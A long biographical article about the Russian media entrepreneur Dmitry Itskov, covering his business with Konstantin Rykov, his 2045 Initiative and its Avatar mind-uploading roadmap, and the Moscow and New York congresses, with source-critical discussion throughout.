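# Dmitry Itskov: from Russian online media to the 2045 Initiative

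## Education and the media company New Media Stars

Dmitry Itskov, born in 1980, is a Russian entrepreneur who made his money in online media in Moscow. He spent about a decade building a group of Russian websites with Konstantin Rykov, an internet producer who later sat in parliament for United Russia, Vladimir Putin's party. Itskov then founded the 2045 Initiative, a non-profit that aims to move human minds into artificial bodies by 2045.

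Mind uploading, a term that comes up in almost everything written about Itskov, is the proposed copying or transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. The usual idea is to scan a brain finely enough to record how its cells connect and behave, build a working model from that record, and run the model on a computer. If the computer runs a copy rather than a transferred mind, the original person still dies when the brain dies, and what survives is something that remembers having been that person.

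Supporters of life extension also worry about this. *An Interview With Dmitry Itskov of Russia 2045*, a post on the longevity site Fight Aging!, warns that replacing the brain carelessly would be "an expensive form of suicide" that leaves a copy behind. The post suggests a gradual route, in which tiny machines replace neurons one by one. Each machine would take over its neuron's function and stored data while staying connected to the surrounding living tissue. Itskov prefers to call the whole process "personality transfer".

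A brain-computer interface reads brain signals and turns them into commands for a machine. Electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull pick up electrical activity, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movements. It then sends the matching command to a cursor or robotic arm. The mind stays in the brain, and the interface only has to decode a few intentions. Uploading would require reproducing the person, so even a very good interface would not solve that problem.

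### The business with Rykov

Itskov comes from Bryansk, a city southwest of Moscow. He studied in Moscow at the Plekhanov Russian Academy of Economics, now the Plekhanov Russian University of Economics. According to Rubleva's magazine profile *I, Robot* (2013), he was in the faculty of corporate management. At the academy he met Rykov, who was about a year older and had been producing websites professionally since 1998, which was early for Russia. In 1999, at 18 or 19, Itskov joined Rykov's web magazine.

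David Segal's New York Times profile, *This Man Is Not a Cyborg. Yet* (June 2013), is the main account of what came next. The company that grew out of the partnership was first called Goodoo Media. Its sites included tarakan.ru (Russian for "cockroach") and Dni.ru ("days"), an online newspaper. The company later added games sites, a book publisher and an internet television channel, and changed its name to New Media Stars.

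The company's projects are hard to separate exactly from Rykov's own. From 2002 Rykov also ran the internet department of Channel One, the state television broadcaster. He produced a second online newspaper, Vzglyad, and published and promoted the best-selling novelists Sergey Minaev and Eduard Bagirov.

Itskov handled business development and management, with a staff of about 250. He said the money came from advertising. In the March 2012 interview that Fight Aging! excerpted, he described the business as "a few internet newspapers", an internet TV channel, a kind of blog service and an email service, and he spoke in the present tense about producing the TV channel. *Второй международный конгресс «Глобальное будущее 2045»* (Куне and Тучина, 2013), a conference report in a Russian philosophy journal, dates the founding of his new project to February 2011, so he seems to have kept working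 in media for some time after he began pursuing immortality.

### Who founded the company, and when

Short biographies often say that Itskov founded New Media Stars in 2005. Segal's profile instead describes a joint business with Rykov that began earlier and took that name later. Other accounts call Rykov the head of the company and do not mention a founder.

The limited company Newmedia Stars entered the Russian company register in Moscow in 2006. Its registration number, 1067759040414, shows the year of entry in the second and third digits (06) and the region in the next two (77, for Moscow). A Russian company keeps its number when it changes its name, so this legal entity dates from 2006 even if it had a different name then. An earlier Goodoo company could have existed beside it or before it. The number doesn't show who had the idea or who owned the shares.

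Itskov's own story also fits badly with a start in 2005. He told Rubleva that in that year, sitting in his office, he realised that earning and spending money had begun to bore him. This makes more sense if he had already been in business with Rykov for several years, as in Segal's version, than if the company was only months old. The safest description is that Itskov and Rykov built up and ran New Media Stars together, starting around 1999, and that 2005 is at best the date of a new name or a reorganisation.

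### Political work

The company also had political sites, including zaputina.ru ("for Putin"). Evgeny Morozov, a writer on the internet and political power, has described its work for United Russia as propaganda. On 17 June 2013, the Moscow business daily Kommersant linked both Itskov and Rykov to large PR campaigns for the party.

Itskov replies that the company took no money from the party. No document directly contradicts this, but his denial does not rule out political support from other sources. The American public radio programme The World (2018) reported that in 2007 Vladislav Surkov, then a senior official in Putin's administration, organised private fundraisers for Rykov's ventures. According to the programme, Rykov in return worked out ways to improve the Kremlin's image online. He advertised pro-Kremlin articles on the portal Mail.ru, humour sites and pornographic sites, which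 won the government supporters it had not reached before. That December, Rykov won his seat in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, at the age of 28.

Both accounts can be true. Money from private donors is not party money, even when a Kremlin official asked for it, and "Rykov's ventures" may not have included the one he shared with Itskov. The World's reporting makes it more likely that New Media Stars benefited from official favour in these years, but it is about Rykov and is not evidence that Itskov took part in the arrangement.

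Itskov's personal involvement in political work is better documented. On 16 December 2009, President Dmitry Medvedev awarded him an official commendation by order 858-rp. The stated reason was his active participation in making an internet documentary, *War 08.08.08. The Art of Betrayal*, about Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008. A presidential commendation is a formal expression of thanks and ranks below a state medal. Still, it links Itskov to a political film that the Kremlin thought worth rewarding, little more than a year before he started the 2045 Initiative. This makes it difficult to see him purely as the commercial manager of a company whose politics were handled by Rykov. The commendation does not show who paid for the film.

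### How rich was he?

Many articles call Itskov a billionaire, but press descriptions vary, sometimes within a single story. When the Associated Press covered his New York congress in June 2013, the photo caption called him a "Russian billionaire", while the article itself, *Russian tycoon wants to move mind to machine* (Svensson, 2013), called him a "multimillionaire". Rubleva's profile, published two months earlier, used "billionaire" in the headline and "media magnate" in the text. In Fortune, *How would you like to invest in immortality* (Dillow, 2013) called him a "multi-millionaire".

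*How Long Is Immortality?* (Shanks, 2014), a post on a bioethics blog, described Itskov as an internet millionaire who had insisted in 2013 that he was not a billionaire. When he met a group of reporters before the congress, he declined to say how much money he had, according to Digital Trends, which also reported that his plans would cost more than he had.

The only specific figure came in March 2016, when Kate Palmer wrote in the Telegraph that Itskov had made "a reported £1bn" from his Moscow news-publishing company. The word "reported" suggests that the figure came from another source, and it is hard to reconcile with what is known about the business. The company had a staff of 250, so £1bn amounts to £4m per employee, which would be extraordinary for a group of websites funded by advertising. It is also hard to see how he could have become a billionaire from that company in the three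 years after his denial, since the rouble lost about half its value against the pound between mid-2013 and early 2016.

Itskov had a motive to understate his fortune, because in 2013 he was asking other rich people for money. Still, the better evidence suggests he was a multimillionaire rather than a billionaire. Even that description relies on press reports, without published financial accounts to support it.

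## Founding the 2045 Initiative and looking for money, 2011 to early 2013

Itskov traces his decision to leave business to 2005, when a share offer made him doubt whether he wanted to spend his life earning money. He told Rubleva that he wanted to be part of "some large social project" instead. Tracy Alloway, a Financial Times correspondent, reported in Gizmodo's *Millionaire in the machine* that he called the change a "spiritual awakening".

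In a May 2013 interview excerpted in Fight Aging!'s *An Interview With Dmitry Itskov*, he said he then started meeting "spiritual masters" and asking them about the soul and the nature of a human being. He was consulting scientists at the same time, and he said the plan for the Avatar project grew out of both sets of conversations.

He had given a more down-to-earth account a year earlier, in the March 2012 interview that Fight Aging! excerpted. He spoke of illness in his family, the death of his grandparents, and Stephen Hawking, the physicist who kept working although he could barely move or speak. The two accounts are compatible, but both come from Itskov, years after the event and while he was promoting the project. The awakening may have been real, but he stayed in the media business for at least six years after 2005 and worked on the Georgia war film in that time.

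In March 2013 Itskov told the reporter for Digital Trends' *How one Russian millionaire wants to save the world … with immortal cyborgs* that for a while he had wanted to sell everything he owned and "go to work for the country". He did not say what work he meant, but a state post would have been a realistic hope for a man with a presidential commendation and a business partner who had sat in parliament. He said his interest in life extension and his spiritual search came along at the same time and gave him another outlet for his energy.

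No source gives a date for Itskov's departure from New Media Stars or for a sale, or names a buyer. *Dmitry Itskov* (Danaylov, 2012) introduced him as the company's founder and president in March 2012, and *5 billionaires who want to live forever* (Alsever and Krasnove, 2013) still called him its president in April 2013. By that June, The Verge's *Dmitry Itskov wants to help you live forever by swapping your body* called him a "former media mogul", and Alloway used a similar phrase. The change of wording would fit a departure in the spring of 2013, but it is weak evidence because journalists often take such labels from older articles.

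### The founding

Itskov founded the Initiative in February 2011 as Russia 2045, with Russian specialists in neural interfaces, robotics and artificial organs. Its stated aim was to move a person's personality to "a more advanced non-biological carrier" and to extend life, if possible without limit. Its manifesto gave Russia the leading role.

Itskov did not come to the idea through the American futurist movement. According to Danaylov, who interviews futurists for a blog and podcast, Itskov did not at first know about the singularity, the predicted point at which technology advances too fast for people to follow. By early 2012 he had presented his project at the Singularity Summit, a gathering of people who took that prediction seriously.

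The number of scientists who worked for the Initiative is hard to establish. Popular Science's *Billionaires* (2012) reported the Initiative's claim to have hired 30. Alsever and Krasnove repeated the number and described the 30 as top Russian scientists who would create an international research centre. Yet in April 2013 Itskov told Rubleva that he would reveal the names of his Russian and American team only at the June congress. The famous scientists whom journalists linked to the Initiative in the meantime, such as the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky and the Harvard geneticist George Church, were congress speakers, and speaking at a conference is a much smaller commitment than joining a research project.

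### The Avatar project

The Avatar project has four stages, each with a target date.

Avatar A, which the Initiative planned for 2015 to 2020, was to be a humanlike robot that a person controls by thought through a brain-computer interface. This was the most plausible stage, because monkeys had already moved robotic arms using signals from their brains. Popular Science's *Will People Alive Today Have the Opportunity to Upload Their Consciousness* pointed out in early 2012 that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had its own programme called Avatar, which aimed to let soldiers steer two-legged machines from a distance. Itskov also wanted sensations to travel back from the robot to its user. He told Digital Trends that science could already transfer four of the five senses and that taste would not be difficult.

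In Avatar B, planned for 2020 to 2025, surgeons would move a living brain into an artificial body at the end of a person's life. A life-support system inside the body would feed the brain and connect it to the outside world. To support this stage, Itskov argued that scientists had long known how to isolate a brain. He and Danaylov discussed experiments that the American surgeon Robert White and his Soviet counterparts carried out in the 1960s. Rubleva describes a Soviet experiment from the 1920s, in which the physiologist Sergei Bryukhonenko kept a dog's severed head alive for nearly two hours with a machine that circulated its blood. Rubleva reports that the Initiative hoped Avatar B would add up to 200 or 300 years to a life. Because the brain would still be living tissue, someone would also have to stop it from ageing.

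Avatar C replaces the brain. Between 2030 and 2035, scientists would build a computer model of the brain and of human consciousness, then transfer an individual's personality into an artificial brain. No biological brain remains at this stage of the Initiative's roadmap, so the question of whether the result is the same person or a copy first arises here. Some press accounts get this stage wrong. Digital Trends described it as a second brain transplant, this time with memories and personality intact, which makes it almost the same as Avatar B.

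Avatar D, planned for 2045, is a body "like a hologram". A hologram is a pattern of light and cannot compute, so the mind would have to run somewhere else. In Digital Trends' account, it would run in a network like the internet and could appear in bodies around the world or on other planets. Popular Science, which was favorable about the earlier stages, did not expect a conscious hologram this century.

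The Initiative added much broader predictions to these dates in a 2012 video, *2045: A New Era for Humanity*. It predicted that by 2020, Avatar A would be as popular as the car, every home would have android servants, and there would be flying cars. From 2040 to 2050, bodies made of tiny robots would take any shape their owners wanted. After 2045, people would find war and violence unacceptable and devote themselves mainly to spiritual self-improvement.

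Church told Segal of the New York Times that "there's a lot of dots that aren't connected" in Itskov's plans, and added, "It's not a real road map." The timetable for Avatar C, for example, leaves no time between understanding the brain and reproducing one. In the video, researchers spend 2030 to 2035 reverse-engineering the brain and end up only "very close" to understanding consciousness, but the first successful transfer of a personality also happens in 2035. The timetable also lists no experiments that would show the method was ready to try on a person. Itskov told The Verge that the two big challenges were understanding the brain and understanding consciousness, and that consciousness was the harder one.

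Martine Rothblatt, the founder of the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, was more sympathetic and told Segal that the project was "no more wild" than liver and kidney transplants had been in the early 1960s. The first liver transplant patients, in 1963, died within weeks, but by the 1980s the operation was an accepted treatment.

The comparison fits Avatar B best, because that stage also moves a living organ into a new body. But a transplanted kidney works without its nerves, while a brain cut off from its nerves can't see or move anything, and each optic nerve alone has about a million fibres to connect. The comparison doesn't fit Avatar C, because transplant surgeons never had to build a liver from a description of one. Church's criticism is the stronger of the two, and he was a scientist willing to speak at Itskov's congress.

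A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large risks to humanity, took a position between the two. In the Oxford Martin School's *The ethics of brain transplants and immortality*, the researcher wrote that this particular plan sounded optimistic, but that the institute took such developments "very seriously".

### The Moscow congress

Itskov's first big public appeal was the Global Future 2045 congress in Moscow, from 17 to 20 February 2012. Press and Appearances' *Life extension for all* (2012), an announcement from two days after the congress closed, gives an attendance of about 500, including 56 physicists, biologists, philosophers and other scholars. The organisers later claimed more than 1,500 participants in a promotional text for the next congress, carried by Black Tie International Magazine. Neither text explains how attendance was counted. The lower figure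 is probably more reliable, because it was published closer to the event and in a less promotional text.

The congress was meant to produce a resolution asking the United Nations to prioritize radical life extension and the creation of avatars. According to Sociostudies' *On the February 17-20, 2012, International Congress "Global Future 2045" was held* (2012), the closing round table considered several documents, including Itskov's resolution on immortality and a "Manifesto for the New Millennium" compiled by the scholar Barry Rodrigue. Participants could sign either or both, so a list of speakers does not show who supported Itskov's goal.

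Itskov was still working on the UN resolution when he spoke to Danaylov in early March. Only member states can put a draft resolution before the General Assembly, so he needed a government to sponsor it, and his own was the obvious candidate.

In the same interview, Itskov discussed people's fear of the future. In Danaylov's summary, he advised people to dream more often and to focus on the benefits of technology, not only its risks. He did not deny the risks, and he wanted the major religions to help discuss the project's political and ethical implications. But the dangers he stressed in public were mostly those of carrying on without the project. He told Rubleva that natural selection no longer worked on humans and that the species would go through "significant degradation". This argument made radical technology look like the cautious choice, but it did little to address what avatars might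 do to society.

### Billionaires, officials and the Dalai Lama

In June 2012, Itskov published a letter to everyone on the Forbes list of billionaires, which had 1,226 people that year (Popular Science gave the number as 1,266). He urged them to fund research into "cybernetic immortality and the artificial body", and appealed openly to their self-interest. He wrote that they were investing in projects that would bring them "yet another billion" when they could be financing the extension of their own lives "up to immortality".

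None of them publicly pledged any money. Digital Trends wrote that the letter may have been a mistake, because it also gave the impression that immortality would be only for the rich. Itskov told Rubleva that some billionaires had shown interest in private. He later told The Verge that quite prominent politicians, scientists and spiritual figures supported him but were "waiting for the right moment". He did not name these supporters, so his claims cannot be checked. In June 2013 he was still saying that he had taken no outside money.

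Itskov told Rubleva that he had managed to speak to some Russian officials, "but it was inconclusive." She blamed a general Russian distrust of grand abstract ideas after twenty years of upheaval, and quoted a visitor to the Initiative's discussion board who thought the country should first learn to assemble a Lada properly.

Another explanation is that governments will pay for brain research when scientists bring them a research programme. In January 2013 the European Union set aside a billion euros for a computer model of the human brain, a task close to the first half of Avatar C. Itskov promised far more than this, with much less detail. By that spring he had softened the manifesto's insistence on Russia, saying it did not matter which country did the work.

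Itskov had more luck with the Dalai Lama. The two met, and Dillow wrote that the Dalai Lama was "intrigued". Rubleva wrote that he had "reportedly" given his blessing, and Alloway that he had "supposedly" lent his support. None of the three quotes him, so their accounts safely establish only that the meeting took place and that he showed interest. The meeting gave Itskov publicity and some standing with a religious audience, but it did not bring in money.

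### The letter to the United Nations

In March 2013 Itskov appealed to the UN again, this time with an open letter to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon. The signatories listed in the organisers' press release on Cision included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, by then a director of engineering at Google, and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize Foundation, which runs technology competitions. Theodore Berger, who was developing memory implants at the University of Southern California, also signed, as did James Martin, a major donor to Oxford University.

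In the letter, the signatories wrote that humanity could either slide "into the abyss of global degradation" or find a new model of development. They called for a combined scientific and spiritual revolution that would lead to "neo-humanity". They also invited Ban to the New York congress that June.

Over lunch with reporters, Itskov explained why he thought this was the UN's business. He said politicians working on sustainable development thought too small and too short-term, and that his project could be "even better". An artificial body would need no shelter and would eat only for pleasure, he argued, so people would put far less strain on the planet. But by his own timetable, these bodies were decades away, while the environmental problems he wanted to solve already existed. The bodies would also need energy and materials, and someone would have to manufacture billions of them.

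The reports from New York by Alloway and by Vice mention neither Ban nor any UN response. The letter showed that Itskov could now get well-known technologists to sign a joint statement, though signing committed them only to a discussion.

### Turning to investors

By then Itskov had changed his approach to money. He had wanted to run the project as a non-profit, expecting that once he raised the question, everyone would see that it was possible and take an interest. "It was naive thinking, I have to be honest," he told Dillow and other reporters in March 2013. He now believed that without business opportunities along the way, nobody would stay interested for ten or twenty years, least of all the entrepreneurs who could afford to pay.

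He planned to announce a new company at the June congress. It would open as a research centre and later grow into an incubator for young firms working on brain-machine interfaces and related technology. For the first ten years it would operate like a non-profit, putting all its profits back into research. After that it would start paying its investors, who would also be among the first to get artificial bodies, which Itskov expected to be ready in the 2040s.

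The offer was hard to sell as an investment. Many venture capital funds aim to return their investors' money within about ten years, but Itskov's company would only start paying out then. The place in the queue was also less useful to older investors. Someone who was 60 in 2013 would be 87 in 2040, and would have to survive until then by ordinary means or count on Avatar B arriving on time. The offer made most sense to a rich person in their thirties, like Itskov, or to someone who would have paid for the research anyway.

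It also revived the complaint about the Forbes letter. Itskov insisted that the technology was for rich and poor alike, and told Alloway that immortality would one day be a basic human right. The rich would get it first, as a reward for paying. He asked Dillow and the other reporters why investors shouldn't "get their artificial bodies first" if they were the ones who made the technology available to everybody.

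The two promises can fit together, since early buyers of many technologies have paid high prices that helped make later versions cheap. But Itskov described in some detail what investors would receive, and didn't explain how everyone else would get a body, when, or at what price. The rule about reinvesting profits would lapse after ten years, long before there were any bodies to sell. After that, the company would owe its investors a return, and nothing in the plan as he described it required the company to sell cheaply. A head start of a few years may be acceptable if the technology would not otherwise exist, but it is more serious when the people waiting are dying in the meantime.

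Itskov funded the Initiative himself until investors came forward. He told Vice in June 2013 that he had spent $3 million of his own money on it, and Alloway reported the same figure as his total by the end of the New York congress. Neither report breaks the sum down or names a laboratory or research grant that it paid for. The visible expenses were the two congresses, the publicity around them and a robot head in Itskov's likeness, whose cost he would not disclose.

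Spread over the 28 months since the founding, $3 million comes to a little over $100,000 a month. That is a lot for one person to spend on a cause, and enough to run a campaign with large conferences. The scientists working on the European brain model were not proposing to move anyone's mind into it, yet their budget was more than 300 times the $3 million.

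## The New York congress of June 2013

The Initiative held its second Global Future 2045 congress, which Itskov paid for, on 15 and 16 June 2013 at Alice Tully Hall in New York's Lincoln Center. Segal reported in *This man is not a cyborg* that tickets started at $750 and that about two weeks beforehand the organisers had sold around 400, roughly half the total.

MIT Technology Review (2013) put the cost of the congress at $3 million, including payments to speakers. Itskov said he had spent that much on the whole Initiative, including a congress in Moscow, so the magazine may have mistaken his total spending for the cost of one event. The payments gave speakers a reason to attend that was unrelated to immortality.

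The hall has 1,089 seats. *Brain Engineering, CRISPRs, Mindclone* (Sterling, 2013) reports an audience of more than 1,000, while Vice mentioned a "couple hundred conference-goers and press". More than 230 journalists attended, and neither figure separates paying visitors from guests and reporters.

### Who spoke, and for what

All eight speakers named in the Initiative's April publicity attended, including Kurzweil, Minsky and Church. Global Future 2045's *Acknowledgements* in the congress proceedings lists 35 speakers. Two of them, the roboticist David Hanson and the artificial intelligence researcher Ben Goertzel, did not give their talk. The physicist Roger Penrose appeared only by video, as Dambrot (2013) noted in *The world according to Itskov*.

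The most committed speakers already worked on mind uploading or had ties to the Initiative. Its science director, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, spoke about modelling one particular person's brain. He explained in *Review of GF2045-2013 in New York* that researchers would need repeated experiments to find out how much detail such a model has to include. Ken Hayworth, who develops ways to slice and image brain tissue, spoke about mapping the connections between neurons. Witali Dunin-Barkowski of the Russian Academy of Sciences presented a project to reverse-engineer the brain. According to Koene, the project had early funding from the Initiative, which makes it a rare named example of research that Itskov's organisation paid for.

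Koene thought that by 2018 it would be feasible to start a project to emulate a fruit fly's brain. Dambrot's report changed this to finishing one by 2018. Under Koene's timeline, the Avatar project's schedule left 17 years between starting to emulate a fly's brain and transferring a human mind. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's.

Other speakers simply presented their own research. Church talked about CRISPR, then a new tool for editing genes. Ed Boyden of MIT presented optogenetics, in which researchers genetically modify neurons so that light can switch them on or off. Jose Carmena and Michel Maharbiz of Berkeley discussed "neural dust", then still only a design for tiny wireless sensors that would sit among the neurons and report their activity by ultrasound. All of this could help someone who wanted to copy a brain, but a scientist can do the work without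 having that goal. In their generally favourable report, *This is what the world will look like In 2045*, Dillow and Krasnove (2013) also pointed out that speaking at the congress did not imply endorsement.

Peter Diamandis gave a talk with "Immortal Planetary Meta-Intelligence" in the title, but Digital Trends' *Land of the God-Men* reported that he never mentioned Itskov's goal of immortality in machines. He told the reporter in the lobby that uploading was "eventual" but not on his "immediate focus horizon". Minsky also supported Itskov less than his presence suggested. Koene reported that Minsky saw no theoretical objection to copying a mind, and Sterling reported that Minsky doubted people would become machines with replaceable parts by 2045.

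Theodore Berger is harder to classify, because he had signed Itskov's letter to the UN but spoke about his own memory implant, in a talk that got a standing ovation. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, turns short-term memories into long-term ones. Berger's team recorded the signals going into and out of it while animals learned, worked out the mathematical relation between the two, and programmed that relation into a chip. The team then suppressed the hippocampus with a drug. Electrodes fed the incoming signals to the chip, which calculated the output and sent it on to the brain, and the animals could form long-term memories again.

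This was the strongest evidence at the congress that electronics could take over part of the brain's work. But the chip reproduced the processing of only one region, and the rest of the living brain supplied its input and used its output. Berger told MIT Technology Review that he had never wanted to become a machine but had changed his mind as parts of his body broke down: "If I needed to become a machine I would."

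### The robot head

The press had reported an early humanoid replica of Itskov in May 2012. For the New York congress, he ordered a new robot head in his likeness from Hanson Robotics in Texas. *World’s Most Human-Like Android To Be Unveiled At Global Future 2045 Congress* (2013), the 2045 Initiative's announcement of 25 April, described the "Dmitry Avatar-A head" as if it were finished, although Hanson's team was still building it. Hanson said in the announcement that the head could make eye contact, recognise faces and hold a natural spoken conversation.

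Hanson told Segal that most robotic heads had 20 motors and his own had 32, but this one would have 36, enough to simulate all the major muscle groups of the face. Itskov would sit in another room, watching a screen that showed the view from the robot's eyes and a wider picture of the scene. Sensors would pick up his movements, and the head would copy his expressions. It would speak in his own voice, with its lips moving in time.

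Hanson's earlier robot portraits had talked on their own, using speech recognition and simple artificial intelligence. He said in Digital Trends' *Playing God* that with this one, "the ghost is still inside the human body."

The name "Avatar-A" overstated what the head could do. The head had no body and took no signals from the brain, so even a perfect demonstration would not have produced the thought-controlled robot planned for the project's first stage.

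Hanson did not demonstrate the head at the congress. The programme in Black Tie International Magazine's *Global Future 2045 International Congress* listed him and Goertzel on stage at 3.05 on Saturday afternoon. That day the organisers announced that Hanson was still "tinkering" with the head at home and would present on Sunday. Robohub's *World's most human-like android wasn't unveiled at GF2045* (2013) reports that staff stretched out Sunday's talks while they waited. Hanson arrived at 5.30 with his wife and child, and staff hurried him into a room by the stage. At six Itskov closed the congress without mentioning the head.

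Hanson told Robohub by email that his team had worked through Friday and Saturday night but could not finish in time, and that Itskov had cancelled the talk because he was not satisfied with the robot. Itskov said in a statement that the head had arrived "in a much too premature condition to show to the public". A publicist for the congress told Digital Trends that it did not work well enough for the stage and, she guessed, did not even look like him. Dambrot attributed the talk's absence to a "scheduling conflict", which Hanson's email contradicts.

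Some scientists at the congress told Vice that missing a deadline was typical of Hanson, whom they regarded as an artist. Itskov told Vice that he was responsible for disappointing the audience. This was fair, since Hanson had warned in his Digital Trends interview that the schedule was "fantastically short", and the Initiative had advertised the robot in the present tense seven weeks before the event.

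### Ishiguro's double

Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist from Osaka, brought a working robot copy of himself, called a Geminoid (from the Latin for "twin"). It sat on stage, nodding and moving its lips and eyes but not its arms or legs, while a hidden loudspeaker played his voice. From ten rows back it could pass for a person, according to The Moscow Times' *Tycoon Wants to Move Mind to Machine* (2013). Sterling at first mistook it for one of the human speakers. Ishiguro attributed the effect to small unconscious movements he had programmed into it, such as blinking, lowering the chin and swaying slightly.

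He used the android to meet students at a research institute two hours from his laboratory, controlling it over the internet and watching them through a webcam. He told the audience that the institute refused to pay him when he sent the android.

The joke depends on there being only one Ishiguro. His memories, decisions and conversation stay in his own brain, and the android relays his voice and some of his movements. If the connection fails, the android can't speak for him, and if he dies, it can't carry on as him, however realistic its face is. A transferred mind would have to remember and decide inside the machine, without a human operator. A remote-controlled double can therefore let a person act at a distance, but making it more lifelike does not bring it any closer to prolonging that person's life. Ishiguro has continued his work with androids, and Kageyama (2026) reported on him talking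 to a Geminoid at a robotics summit in Tokyo in May 2026.

The other popular demonstration came from Nigel Ackland, an Englishman who had lost part of his right arm in a metal-smelting accident and now wore an advanced artificial hand. He told the audience it had made him feel human again. Sensors in the arm picked up movements of his remaining muscles, and he felt nothing through the fingers. Some visitors misunderstood how it worked. Orselli (2013), in *Do You Want to Live Forever?*, wrote that Ackland's brain controlled the arm, and Dillow and Krasnove called it "mind-controlled". The prosthesis was impressive, but it was not the brain-computer interface that Avatar A required.

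### Governments, copies and boredom

Itskov wanted governments and the United Nations to steer human evolution towards a common goal. "We shouldn't just observe the wonderful entrepreneurs," he said in an interview that The Moscow Times carried; "we need to move ahead systematically." James Martin had given a reason for urgency in an opening talk on Saturday, nine days before his death. He warned that food shortages could kill more than a billion people by the middle of the century.

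Diamandis took almost the opposite view. He told the congress that change was so fast that he did not believe "any of our existing government systems can handle it". He expected companies to do more than governments to shape the century. In his talk, he said that the cost of food had fallen 13-fold over a hundred years and the cost of communication more than 1,000-fold, and he credited technology rather than political planning.

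His figures make a good case for leaving phones and transport to business. They are less relevant to brain research, where the big new programmes of 2013 were public, including a $100 million American initiative whose White House launch Church and Boyden had attended in April. Robohub's *Global Future 2045 takes a hard look at today* (2013) also quotes Diamandis as saying that the power to do great things always comes with the power to do harm. That is a reason to want some public control, even if governments are slow. Itskov's practical difficulty was that no government was willing to start.

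Martin also predicted that people with the best technology would become a new aristocracy. Kurzweil was less worried. Citing early mobile phones, he said, "Only the rich have these technologies when they don't work," and argued that they are cheap by the time they work. But a failed brain transfer, unlike a faulty phone, could kill its user. Fewer rich people might therefore volunteer for the early versions, and without those early customers the price may not fall.

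Speakers also returned to the question of whether uploading moves a person or copies one. Koene called the hacking of digital minds a "huge problem" and suggested keeping a backup, which assumes that a mind can be copied. By contrast, the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that consciousness depends on quantum states inside neurons, a controversial theory he developed with Penrose. Quantum teleportation could in principle send such states to another carrier, but it destroys the original state. A mind that depends on these states could therefore move without leaving a duplicate, but it could not be backed up.

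Lazar Puhalo, a retired archbishop of the Orthodox Church in America who had studied physics and neurobiology, doubted the whole project, saying "a lot of this stuff can't be done." He also thought that immortality would be "deathly boring", and that much of what makes people human is in the body and engineers might not be able to build it into a machine. Before the congress, he had told Segal he feared that the makers of avatars would build their own prejudices into them.

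Boredom is the weakest of these objections, because a long life need not be compulsory. The text on the back of the delegates' name badges, which Orselli copied out, presented immortality as a "right to choose", and someone who had had enough could presumably stop. The objection about the body is more serious. Itskov accepted that his plan would leave part of human experience behind, and thought the loss worthwhile: "We're always losing something for what we're doing. We're always paying." That works as an answer if people know what they are giving up, but if consciousness were lost in the transfer, nobody would be left to enjoy the longer life.

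### How visitors judged it

MIT Technology Review compared the proceedings to a religion, with climate disaster as the apocalypse and undying machines as the rapture, and worried that serious academics had been "bamboozled" into taking part. Parts of the congress reminded Sterling, the editor of a biotechnology magazine, of New Age meetings in the 1970s. He found most sessions largely scientific but left sceptical about much of what he heard. Orselli, a museum consultant, felt he was hearing "answers in search of questions", though the robots and Ackland's arm gave him hope. Digital Trends' reporter liked Itskov but joked that asteroid mining looked like a safer investment.

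People in robotics were kinder. David Peins, who runs an educational robotics company, wrote in Robohub's *Dreaming of Robot Avatars* (2013) that he arrived sceptical and left with a better opinion of the congress, though he suspected the organisers of stalling while they waited for the head. Frank Tobe, Robohub's other reviewer, called the event worthwhile and complained that the media had concentrated on androids and endless life instead of Itskov's wish for a public debate about technology. But the headline about the world's most human-like android came from the Initiative's own press release.

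Vice titled its report *Dmitry Itskov's Immortal Robots Hit the Big Stage, in Name Only* and treated the missing head as a sign of how audacious the timetable was. The best telepresence avatar on stage that weekend, a second body for a person to use at a distance, could not move its arms or legs. Itskov told Vice he expected to have working ones within seven years.

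## The Initiative and Itskov's public role since the congress

The Avatar project's deadline for its first stage was 2020, seven years after the New York congress. Itskov did not seem worried about it. On the Monday after the congress, he told Vice that primitive avatars could already be walking among us. On 17 and 19 August 2013, the mass-market newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda ran two articles with his words as headlines. In one he called himself a "modest producer of immortality", and in the other he promised that the recipe would be ready by 2045.

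Little is documented after that. There is no record of a third Global Future 2045 congress, and it is unclear when the Initiative last posted news on its website.

### Where the money went

Itskov had planned to launch his investment company in New York. No available source names the company, any investor who joined it or any start-up it backed. Bolton wrote in *Russian billionaire Dmitry Itskov seeks 'immortality' by uploading his brain* (2016) that Itskov was "pouring his fortune" into the Initiative. This suggests he was still paying for it himself three years after the congress, but Bolton doesn't say how much.

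The research centre and the incubator are likewise known only from announcements. Apart from the robot head that Itskov ordered from Hanson, there is evidence of money going to two scientists. Witali Dunin-Barkowski's brain project had early funding from the Initiative. Randal Koene, the Initiative's science director, secured Itskov's backing within months of the 2012 collapse of his employer, the nanotechnology company Halcyon Molecular, according to Popular Science's 2014 profile *The Neuroscientist Who Wants To Upload Humanity To A Computer*. The profile doesn't give the amount or specify whether it paid for a salary, for research or for Carboncopies, the hub Koene had already set up for advocates of uploading.

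Much of Koene's work was recruiting. He kept a colour-coded chart of researchers, with an inner circle for those who were "onboard" and an outer one for those whose goals were compatible with his. He looked for research that could help uploading and tried to advance it, whether or not the researchers had asked for help. The people on the chart therefore did not necessarily take the Initiative's money or share its aim.

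Jose Carmena, one of the Berkeley scientists who presented neural dust at the congress, told Popular Science that he and his colleagues had wanted to get people with a lot of funding to invest in important questions. "That doesn't mean we have the same goal," he added. Nothing shows that Itskov later funded the neural dust work.

Koene stayed active, appearing as a guest on Knowing Neurons' *Uploading the Brain* (2018), a podcast about how mind uploading might work, and speaking at a brain emulation workshop in 2024. Foresight Institute's speaker page, *Randall A. Koene*, introduces him as a co-founder of Carboncopies. These appearances are part of Koene's own career and should not be counted as the Initiative's work without some sign that it was still paying him.

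### *The Immortalist*

Itskov's best-documented appearance after 2013 was in *The immortalist* (2016), an episode of the BBC science series Horizon. Tristan Quinn directed and produced the episode, which aired on BBC Two on 16 March.

Speaking to the BBC in 2016, Itskov promised to make sure within the next 30 years that "we can all live forever". That put his final date at 2046, barely later than the Initiative's target of 2045. He said he was "100 per cent confident" and would not have started otherwise. That reason shows his commitment to the plan but is not evidence that it would work.

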